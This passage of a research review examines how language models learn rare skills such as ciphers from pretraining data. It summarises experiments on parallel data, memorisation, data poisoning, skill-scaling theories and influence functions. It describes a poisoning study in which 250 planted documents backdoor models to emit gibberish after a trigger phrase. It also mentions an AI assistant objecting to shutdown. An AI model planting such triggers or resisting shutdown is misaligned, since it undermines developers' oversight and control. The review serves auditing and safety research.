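How much a model learns from examples can also depend on how they are placed in the corpus. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, added pairs of translated sentences to a mostly English corpus and varied where they put them. The pairs, which were Chinese-English or Indonesian-English, made up about 2.7% of the training text, so they were not rare. The table shows scores for translation from Indonesian into English with five examples in the prompt.

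| Position of the translated sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None added | 1.0 |
| Throughout training, but apart from their translations | 13.9 |
| Throughout training, next to their translations | 33.7 |
| At the end of training, next to their translations | 39.1 |

The second and third models trained on the same sentences and differed only in whether each sentence appeared next to its translation. Placing the translations side by side more than doubled the score. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

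Similarly, the model trained without added pairs was more likely to translate a word correctly if the word and its translation had appeared close together somewhere in the corpus, even by accident.

The direction of the examples also mattered. A model that ended its training with pairs running only from English to Indonesian scored 44.2 in that direction. In the other direction it scored 0.07, which was lower than the score of a model trained without any pairs. If the same is true of ciphers, a model trained mostly on plain text followed by its encoded form could learn to encode but not to decode. An auditor should therefore test both directions and check whether the plain or the encoded text comes first on the pages that contain examples.

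A small, informal experiment suggests that models also need paired translations to learn a rare code. A researcher fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized Anthropic models on text in which each letter was replaced by a random name and the names were joined together. The models saw about 80,000 short sequences 40 times each, without translations. They remained bad at predicting the encoded text, and when they answered questions in the code, their answers mostly decoded to gibberish. They did much better with encodings that are common on the web, such as base64, and somewhat better with the rare code when the training data included translations.

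This was a quick test, which the researcher invited others to repeat. Strings of names may be an especially awkward code, and fine-tuning on a few million tokens differs from pretraining on trillions. Still, the result fits the evidence from translation, since a model can learn what a code looks like from encoded text alone, but not what it means.

### Forgetting, and remembering after one exposure

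A model can lose a skill if it stops seeing examples of that skill during training. When Qorib and colleagues put all the translated pairs at the beginning of training, the model learned to translate but lost the ability completely after the pairs ran out. Web corpora are usually in random order, so examples of a rare skill should keep appearing throughout training. But if a developer puts one source at the beginning, the model could lose whatever it learned from that source.

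In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same for memorised text. They added book passages, invented biographies and test questions to a corpus, with 1 to 256 copies of each. When they added the text only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised it. When they added it only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than it did with the copies spread throughout training.

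However, models retain some of what they see only once. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They chose sequences that each model had seen once, early in training, and excluded those with simple repeating patterns. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each sequence and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the original text.

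The models had not memorised the vast majority of these sequences, but they could reproduce a few long afterwards. Some that seemed forgotten came back later in training without another exposure. The researchers could recover many of these by making small random changes to the model's parameters, trying 200 versions for each sequence. The same method did not recover text that the model had never been trained on, so the sequences must have been stored in the model even when it could not produce them.

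Some of this text may have been less rare than it seemed. The researchers excluded a sequence as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 tokens in a row with another. Their examples include a blogger's disclaimer that readers should verify product claims with the manufacturer and an automatic message from a chat channel. Both look like standard wording that could appear elsewhere in slightly different forms, so the model may have learned each from more than one example.

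A model can memorise a page without learning a skill from it. Wei and colleagues found that one copy of a test question in the training data could help a model answer it, but memorising questions rarely helped with new ones of the same kind. On one pronoun test, models even did worse on questions they had memorised when the format changed. A model could therefore recite a famous joke in rot-13 without being able to decode any other sentence.

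### A rare phrase learned from common ones

Removing every example of a skill from the training data can also show whether a model can learn it without seeing one. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with the English construction in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "a five days" is wrong. They used a corpus of 100 million words, small enough to search thoroughly, and found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of the sentences.

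They trained small models on this corpus and gave them about 2,000 new examples. For each one, they compared the correct phrase with four altered versions:

- "a five beautiful days"
- "beautiful five days"
- "a five days"
- "a beautiful days"

A phrase can be likely just because its words are common. To correct for this, the researchers scored each phrase C by

score(C) = (1/n) × log [p(C | preceding words) / q(C)]

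where n is the length of the phrase, p is the model's probability, and q is the probability based only on how often each token occurs in the corpus. A model passed an item if it gave the correct phrase a higher score than all four alternatives.

Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items. When the researchers removed all 2,448 examples and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, the models still passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But the comparisons all involve the same correct phrase, so a random ranking of the five versions would put it first 20% of the time, which is still well below both scores.

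The researchers' search may have missed some examples. To test whether these could explain the result, they replaced 300 of the known examples with a scrambled version, such as "a five beautiful days". The models barely learned the scrambled version, which suggests that a few hundred missed examples could not explain the result.

To find out what the models had learned from instead, the researchers then removed the construction along with one kind of related phrase at a time, and measured how much the scores of the correct phrases fell.

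| Related text removed | Sentences containing it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| "The beautiful five days" and similar | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few days", "a couple bottles" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| Amounts treated as singular, such as "five miles is a long way" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |

Removing 571,874 random sentences caused a smaller drop, so the loss of text alone does not explain these drops. In phrases like "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", a plural amount is treated as a single thing, which also makes "a beautiful five days" possible. The most similar-looking phrase, "the beautiful five days", contributed almost nothing, perhaps because "the" can go with any plural noun, so the phrase is not an example of a plural amount treated as a single thing.

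An auditor would struggle to predict this result by searching the training data. If a model can build a skill from common parts, removing every direct example may only weaken the skill, and the text that supports it may look little like it. However, the models only had to recognise the correct wording. The result may not carry over to using a construction, which is harder, or to decoding a cipher, which requires an exact answer.

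Misra and Mahowald also found that varied examples teach more. They divided the 2,448 examples into two halves, one that kept reusing the same words and one with more variety. Models trained on the varied half generally gave the construction higher scores. The number of examples is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model can learn from them. For instance, a thousand different sentences in a cipher should be more useful than a thousand copies of the same one.

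### A threshold for learning facts

In the experiments so far, models mostly got worse gradually as they had fewer examples to learn from. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which models learned almost nothing until the examples reached a certain share of the corpus. The researchers invented biographies with five facts about each person, such as a birth date and an employer. They trained models on a mix of these biographies and web pages, then tested whether the models could complete a sentence about one of the facts.

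A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing from them when they made up 25% or less of the text. Its accuracy rose steadily once their share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% but got about 80% of the facts right at 40%. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the share fixed and made the model larger.

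More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. Above a share of about 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed. Below 40%, the training needed grew much faster than the share fell, perhaps faster than exponentially.

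The researchers attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its average loss most by storing patterns from web text, and biographies become worth storing only if they are common enough in the training data. Mathematical accounts of thresholds make this idea precise. Training for longer does not change which kind of text is more useful to store.

This explanation suggests that a model could learn more of the biographies if some were removed. When the researchers kept the total share of biographies the same but used only half as many people, each person came up twice as often, and the larger model's accuracy, measured over all the original people, rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the people, each one was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero. Accuracy therefore depended on how common each fact was, rather than on the total share of biographies.

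Learning a rule can also require a model to pass a threshold. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every page that mentioned "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points. The numbers changed each time, so a model could not succeed by memorising a few answers. Small models again failed, and success required a large enough model or a large enough share of mathematical text. A small model can therefore fail to learn a rule even when its corpus contains many clear examples.

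### Whether count or share matters

Another experiment seems to contradict these results. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many documents an attacker would need to plant in a corpus to change a model's behaviour. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

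"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports that 250 documents were enough to teach every size of model tested to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The larger models trained on more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success seemed to depend on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

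In the biography experiment, by contrast, the model failed to learn the biographies even with a 20% share of the training data and 3,000 repetitions. But that 20% covered 320,000 people, so each biography accounted for only about one in 1.6 million training tokens. The planted documents all taught one response and together accounted for about one in 620,000 tokens even for the largest model, so that response was more common than any one biography. The largest model also had almost 200 times as many parameters as the one that failed.

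The two studies may even agree about the effect of size. In another experiment with biographies, Gu and colleagues estimated that the frequency f a fact needs falls as a model's number of parameters M grows, roughly as M to the power −1.15. Souly and colleagues increased the number of training tokens D in proportion to M. The number of examples needed, N, is proportional to the frequency multiplied by the amount of text:

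N ∝ f × D ∝ M^(−1.15) × M = M^(−0.15)

A larger corpus dilutes the examples, but a larger model can learn from rarer ones, so the two effects almost cancel out. As models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the number of examples needed would fall by only about 37%. Souly and colleagues would probably have missed a change that small, because they tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents. The calculation uses an estimate based on memorised facts, which involve a different kind of learning, so it shows only that the two results are compatible.

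To test whether the number of planted documents matters or their share of the training text, researchers have to keep the model the same size and change only the amount of other text. Souly and colleagues did this for their two smaller models, using half and then double the usual amount, and the planted documents still worked. They also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures, with planted documents making up 0.1% to 5% of the text. The models learned the response after about the same number of planted documents in each case.

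Memorisation does depend on a text's share of the training data. Wei and colleagues trained models of the same size on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same number of copies of each added text. The models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly all the tests. Larger models memorised more from the same number of copies, which again suggests that model size can make up for dilution.

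The results may differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a measure of gibberish rose by more than 50, and by the end of training it had risen by more than 200. Dilution could therefore have weakened the effect considerably without making the attack fail. Wei and colleagues used finer measures and varied the number of copies widely, which would have revealed smaller differences.

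More surrounding text can even help a model learn from rare examples. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested 16 small models on rare words. They took pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", swapped the two nouns, and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the original sentences. Models trained on 100 million words did better on rare words than models of about the same size trained on 10 million, even when the words occurred equally often in both corpora. For example, a word that appeared four times was easier to learn from the larger corpus, even though it made up a ten times smaller share of the text.

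The comparison is not exact because the two groups of models were tested on different words. A plausible explanation for the result is that a model that already knows the other words in a sentence can learn more from it about the unfamiliar one. Similarly, a model with better English may be able to work out a code from fewer examples of encoded messages printed next to their plain text.

A language's share of a corpus is also only a moderate guide to how well a model learns that language. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026), a study of English, Dutch and Chinese, found that each language's share explained about half the variation in scores in that language before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it explained 37% for English and Dutch but only 14% for Chinese. A language's share and its amount of text usually rise together, so this result cannot show which matters more.

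These experiments suggest that dilution does the most harm when a model must store many separate facts or passages. It matters less when all the examples teach one simple response, and additional ordinary text can help when a model needs it to interpret the examples. A cipher is probably closer to the last two cases, because every page in rot-13 uses the same 26 letter replacements and knowing English helps a model interpret them. If so, a few hundred or a few thousand good examples might be enough for a large model, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

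That is still a guess, because a cipher is harder to learn than a single response to a phrase, and small models can fail to learn even a clearly demonstrated rule. Researchers could test it by inventing a cipher, adding between 100 and 100,000 examples to corpora of different sizes, and training models of several sizes on each. They would need to include some examples without the plain text, since evidence from translation suggests that models would learn much less from these.

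## Theories of how rare a learnable skill can be

Retraining experiments suggest that a large model may need only a few hundred or a few thousand good examples to learn a simple rule. But the experiments cover too few skills and model sizes to show how rare a learnable skill can be in general, so several research groups have tried to work this out from theory.

### Skills as separate units

When developers enlarge a model or its corpus, the average loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that explains both. They assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has or lacks each one. In their theory, models learn the most frequently used quanta first, because these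 lower the loss most.

The theory also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, counting from the most used, the skill helps to predict this share of tokens:

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The positive number α determines how fast the frequency drops as the rank k increases. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks, makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it. A model with every skill would have an average loss of a. A model with only the first n skills has an excess loss above that floor of

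Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

Each new skill brings a sudden improvement on a few tokens, but the average over a huge number of skills falls smoothly.

Either the model's size or its data can limit n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model. If a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, then a corpus of D tokens can teach it every skill for which D × pₖ is at least τ. The number of such skills is

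n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

The rarest learnable skill therefore has a frequency of τ/D. If τ were 1,000, a large enough model trained on 10 trillion tokens could learn a skill that helps with one token in 10 billion. Michaud and colleagues did not estimate τ for language, so the value of 1,000 is only an illustration.

### A worked example

To find α, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. They left out the largest model because it did not fit the curve, and got a value of 0.083 from the other six. The table applies the formulas with this value, again assuming that a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn. The last column gives the excess loss as a share of the excess loss of a model with no skills.

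| Last skill learned | Tokens that need it | Corpus required | Excess loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | 1 in 22,000 | 22 million tokens | 54% |
| 1 millionth | 1 in 40 million | 40 billion tokens | 30% |
| 1 billionth | 1 in 70 billion | 70 trillion tokens | 17% |

To halve its excess loss, a model must learn 2^(1/α) times as many skills, or about 4,200 times as many. Frequency falls faster than rank rises, so the last skill learned becomes rarer by a factor of

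2^((α+1)/α) = 2^(1.083/0.083) ≈ 8,500

This result depends heavily on α. Michaud and colleagues describe fitting a plain power law to the loss, whereas a curve that levels off at a floor would give a larger α. DeepMind's Chinchilla study allowed for a floor and found an exponent of 0.34 for model size. With that value, the last skill learned would be only about 15 times rarer. Both figures are inferred from the formulas, and they differ so much that the theory cannot yet be used to predict with much precision how rare the next skills a model learns will be.

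### What the theory explains and what it misses

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory by training small networks on 500 puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. For each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd number. The average loss fell smoothly, even though the networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. A puzzle that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, which is a smaller increase than the theory predicts.

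The evidence from language models is weaker. As the Pythia models grew, the loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills, though they concede it may be simpler to treat learning as gradual.

They also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. According to the theory, group size should be proportional to rank to the power −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

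The researchers' theory would explain why GPT-4 could decode common shift ciphers but hardly any of the rare ones, though they did not study ciphers. Their threshold is a number of examples rather than a share of the corpus, which fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 planted documents were enough in corpora of very different sizes. A limit on the number of skills a model can hold would explain why small models never learned rare biographies, however long they trained.

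The theory is a poorer fit for skills that models learn gradually or by chance. GPT-4's accuracy at writing variants of Pig Latin rose gradually with how common each variant was. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models, and which of them learned to continue a repeated sequence seemed to depend on chance.

The theory also has difficulty explaining skills that models learn without any direct examples. Misra and Mahowald's models often recognised the correct wording of phrases like "a beautiful five days" without having seen any. The theory can explain this if the unit that models learn is broader, such as treating a plural amount as a single thing, which "a few days" also requires. But nobody has a list of these units, and the theory is hard to test if researchers can redefine them after each experiment.

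### When learning one skill affects another

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied how skills compete during training by training a small network on two puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rare puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times as long expected if learning time depended only on frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rare puzzle just after learning the common one, a pattern the researchers call the domino effect.

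They trace the effect to how training adjusts a model's parameters. In the simplest method, the size of each adjustment depends on how often a skill comes up, so the model always learns a rare skill slowly. Other methods rescale the adjustments. In an extreme version, every parameter moves by the same amount, and the examples determine only whether it goes up or down. Examples of the common skill determine almost all of these directions until the network has learned it, and then examples of the rare skill do. Adam, a popular training method, falls between the two.

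The researchers summarise this competition in an equation:

duᵢ/dt = −η × pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

Here uᵢ is the part of skill i that the model has not yet learned, pᵢ is the skill's frequency, η sets the overall learning speed, and N₀ represents effort wasted on noise. As the model masters the common skills, their terms in the sum shrink and it learns the rare skill faster.

The equation also implies a limit that the paper does not discuss. Once only one rare skill is left, the model learns it at nearly full speed if pᵢ is much larger than N₀. If pᵢ is much smaller, the speed is again proportional to frequency, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. The domino effect can therefore help only with skills that are common enough to stand out from the noise. In the researchers' simulations, smaller batches of training examples made N₀ larger.

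Learning one skill can also help a model learn another. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two simple puzzles and a third that combined their answers. The network learned the third puzzle right after the first two. When they replaced the third with an unrelated puzzle of the same complexity, the network took much longer to learn it. This result fits the evidence that models can assemble skills from more common ones, which a theory that treats skills as independent cannot explain.

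But skills can also interfere with each other. In simulations with too few parameters for all the skills, the model never learned some of them, and it did worse than random guessing on others because progress on a common skill undid progress on a rare one. An auditor who finds that a model lacks a skill therefore can't conclude that the corpus had too few examples of it.

The two theories predict different scaling exponents for large models, which measure how quickly the loss falls as parameters or data increase. If learning time depends only on frequency, the exponent should be smaller for data than for parameters. If skills are learned one after another, as in the domino model, the two exponents should be equal. The original Chinchilla analysis found 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which is closer to the first prediction. A later reanalysis of the same results found 0.34 and 0.37,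 which is closer to the second. Liu and colleagues find the reanalysis encouraging but do not claim that the domino model fully describes how models improve with scale.

### Adding difficulty to frequency

The theories so far say little about how hard each skill is to learn. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add this to the original theory:

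learning time ∝ difficulty, given the skills the model already has / frequency of use

One example is the function x⁸. It may be hard for a network to learn directly, but much easier once the network can square numbers, because squaring three times gives x⁸. Learning a common skill can therefore make a rare one learnable.

To test this, the researchers trained networks on puzzles that built on simpler ones. When the harder puzzles appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the networks learned the simpler ones first. When the harder puzzles appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of them first, apparently by finding a direct solution. So the mix of training data can determine whether a model builds a skill from simpler ones or learns it directly.

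A similar account could explain why a model that already knows English and the order of the alphabet might need few examples of rot-13, because it would have little left to learn. This is an inference. Minniti and colleagues did not test their theory on ciphers, natural language or large models, and nobody has measured how difficult a cipher is for a model with a given set of skills. Without such a measurement, the theory can explain almost any order of learning after the fact.

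### Feldman's argument for memorising rare cases

All these theories are about skills that many examples share. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman considered cases that a learner sees only once. He asked why accurate models memorise individual training examples, when doing so might seem to teach them nothing about new ones.

Suppose a model must label images of many kinds of bird, and its training data includes only one picture of an unusual kind. The data doesn't show whether that picture is an outlier or belongs to a kind that will come up again. If the data has a long tail, there are many such kinds, and together they make up a substantial share of new cases. A model that doesn't memorise its single examples of these kinds will get many of those cases wrong.

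Feldman proved a lower bound on the cost:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + w × M

M is the expected number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong, and w is the expected frequency of a kind of example that appeared once in training. In data with a long tail, w is roughly one divided by the number of training examples. In a made-up case with a million training examples and a w of half a millionth, a model that fails on 200,000 of the examples it saw once has an error rate at least 10 percentage points higher than necessary (200,000 × 0.0000005 = 0.1). If the data had no long tail, most once-seen examples would be outliers, w would be tiny, and memorising them would improve accuracy by almost nothing.

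*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) supported the argument with experiments on image classifiers. Removing memorised examples from the training set reduced a model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random examples.

Feldman's argument fits factual knowledge well, because a model can name a little-known poet's birthplace only if it has stored that fact. However, the theorem describes what a very accurate learner must do, not what training achieves in practice. The language models that Duan and colleagues studied, for example, had memorised very few of the sequences that appeared only once in their training data. The argument also treats each kind of case separately, so it cannot explain why a few pages in rot-13 could help a model decode all other rot-13 pages.

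### OpenAI's record of falling loss

If models learn common skills first, a falling loss should mean that they are learning rarer ones. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

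The record covers 13 base models, which are models that have had only pretraining. OpenAI tested them on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figures use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model would have a loss of about 0.99 if it gave every correct token a probability of 37%, and about 0.76 if it gave every correct token 47%.

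Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The new rate may not last. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is consistent with gw's argument.

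Mowshowitz also discusses possible distortions. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for this. A tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer tokens usually raises the loss per token, even if the model predicts the text equally well. The set of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

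Broader measures of capability did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026 at predicting the company's code, but it does not show that they acquired skills in general seven times faster.

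### Why the average cannot identify a rare skill

Even if the quantization model is right, the record does not show how rare the newest skills are, because the model's formulas use the loss above a floor, and nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists this difficulty himself.

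The floor can have a large effect. If α is 0.34 and the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the formulas imply that the last skill learned became about 3 times rarer with a floor of zero, or about 12 times rarer with a floor of 0.5. None of the sources makes this calculation, and it is only a rough guide because OpenAI's models differ in their data and training methods as well as their size.

The average loss also doesn't show which skills changed. A skill that saves six bits on one token in a million lowers the average loss by about 0.000004 in OpenAI's units. At the rate Cotra and colleagues calculated for 2026, ordinary progress lowers the loss by that much in about 14 minutes. Better prediction of common functions and variable names could easily cause the same drop, so two models could have the same loss but different rare skills.

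A skill that never helps predict the test text doesn't affect the average. OpenAI's code probably contains little Bengali and few unsigned essays by journalists, so a model could learn to translate Bengali or identify who wrote an unsigned essay without visibly changing the average.

Later training adds to the problem because the record covers only base models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that at a fixed base-model loss, open reasoning models have still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. Some of that improvement may come from later training bringing out skills that pretraining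 had already produced. The loss would then have reflected those skills before users could see them.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can predict how strong a model will be overall after pretraining. Predicting particular abilities is much harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Michaud and colleagues think such forecasts might be possible if someone could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training corpus. However, a developer must think of the skill before making that estimate.

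For skills it has thought of, a developer could measure the loss on separate sets of text. For example, one set could contain random text followed by its base64 encoding. A model that cannot use the code has a loss of about six bits per character on the encoded part, and this should fall towards zero if the model learns to encode. The drop would be obvious in that set but invisible in an average over all text. Researchers have also split loss curves in ways that do not require naming each skill in advance.

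## Estimating which documents taught a skill

Testing a model on base64 can show that it has learned the encoding, but not which documents taught it. Developers could measure a document's contribution by retraining the model without that document, but a corpus can have billions of documents, and each would need its own training run. Data attribution estimates these contributions with less computation. For large models, researchers mostly use influence functions, a technique from statistics that needs only one trained model.

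### The formula

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. The output might be the log-probability that a model gives to the correct decoding of a rot-13 sentence. Ideally, training ends at a point where the documents' effects on the parameters cancel out. Extra weight on one document upsets that balance, and the parameters shift until the other documents' effects restore it. The influence of a document z on an output f is

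influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on the document. ∇ means a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. The document's gradient determines which way training on the document would move the parameters, and the output's gradient shows how much that move would affect the output. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

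The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss over the whole corpus. In directions where the curvature is high, a small change to the parameters raises the loss on other documents a lot, so one document cannot move the parameters far. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. Adding a copy of z to a corpus of N documents changes f by about the influence divided by N, and removing a copy changes it by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

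### A case with two documents

Suppose a model has only two parameters, one for ordinary English and one for rot-13, and they do not interact. Raising either by one unit raises the log-probability of a correct decoding by one. The curvature is 100 for the English parameter, because nearly every document depends on it, and 0.1 for the rot-13 parameter, because few do.

| | News story | Page in rot-13 |
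|---|---|---|
| Push on the English parameter | 2 | 0 |
| Push on the rot-13 parameter | 0 | 1 |
| Score without the Hessian | 2 | 1 |
| Score with the Hessian | 2 / 100 = 0.02 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |

When the calculation includes the Hessian, the page in rot-13 is 500 times as important as the news story, because training on the page changes the model in a way that would raise the loss on hardly any other document. The news story seems twice as important as the page if the Hessian is left out. In a corpus of a million documents, adding a second copy of the page would raise the log-probability by about 0.00001.

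Researchers add a constant, called damping, to the curvature to keep the calculation stable. Damping of 0.4 barely changes the news story's score but lowers the rot-13 page's score from 10 to 2. Damping can therefore understate the influence of documents that teach a rare skill.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) made the calculation possible for models of that size. They replaced the Hessian with a damped approximation that can be inverted even if training stopped early, as it usually does. They also treated the model's layers as independent and left out attention, considering only the layers that process each token separately.

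Within a layer, they used a method called EK-FAC, which builds that layer's part of the Hessian from smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so the full table would have 10¹² entries. EK-FAC stores about three million numbers instead.

The researchers still needed a gradient for every document they scored, and doing this for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. They tried two ways to reduce it. The first was to score only the 10,000 sequences whose distinctive words overlapped most with the question's. This is risky for unusual skills, because it discards relevant documents that are worded differently. The second was to compress the questions' gradients so that hundreds of questions could share one pass through the documents.

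These approximations also change what the method measures. Grosse and colleagues describe the result as the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model, not of retraining it from scratch. They expect the method to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, which is a serious limitation for studying skills that appear suddenly.

When the team looked for training sequences that had influenced an AI assistant's objection to being shut down, the top results for a model with 810 million parameters merely shared phrases such as "continue existing". The top results for the 52-billion-parameter model included a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. A sequence had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. This fits Qorib and colleagues' finding that models learn to translate mainly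 in the direction they have seen.

### Procedures and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare how models learn procedures and facts. They studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The researchers then scored 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on each answer.

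A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. The factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, so each seemed to depend on its own documents. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning also mostly showed no correlation, which suggests that similar wording did not cause the correlation between slope calculations.

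The researchers also checked whether the 500 most influential documents contained the answer.

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found documents in the sample that contained an intermediate result, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but did not rank highly. The mathematical answers were therefore not simply missing from the sample. Material that showed the method did rank highly. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included code or formulas for calculating a slope.

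Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on very rare documents that the sample missed, in which case the study compared only documents of minor importance. They consider this unlikely, partly because the top documents were clearly relevant.

If a model has learned to decode rot-13, its training pages should show the same pattern of influence as they did for the slope questions. All rot-13 pages follow one rule, so the same pages should influence the decoding of many different sentences. If each sentence instead depended on separate pages containing that sentence, the model would probably be reciting. An auditor could use this difference to tell a skill from recall, though none of these researchers tested it on ciphers.

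The sampling problem would be worse for a rare cipher than for arithmetic, because even 5 million random documents could easily include none that use it.

### Tracing a part of the model

The output f can measure how well one component of the model performs its function, instead of being an answer. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used such a measure in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* and counted only gradients for that component's parameters. They mainly studied induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A.

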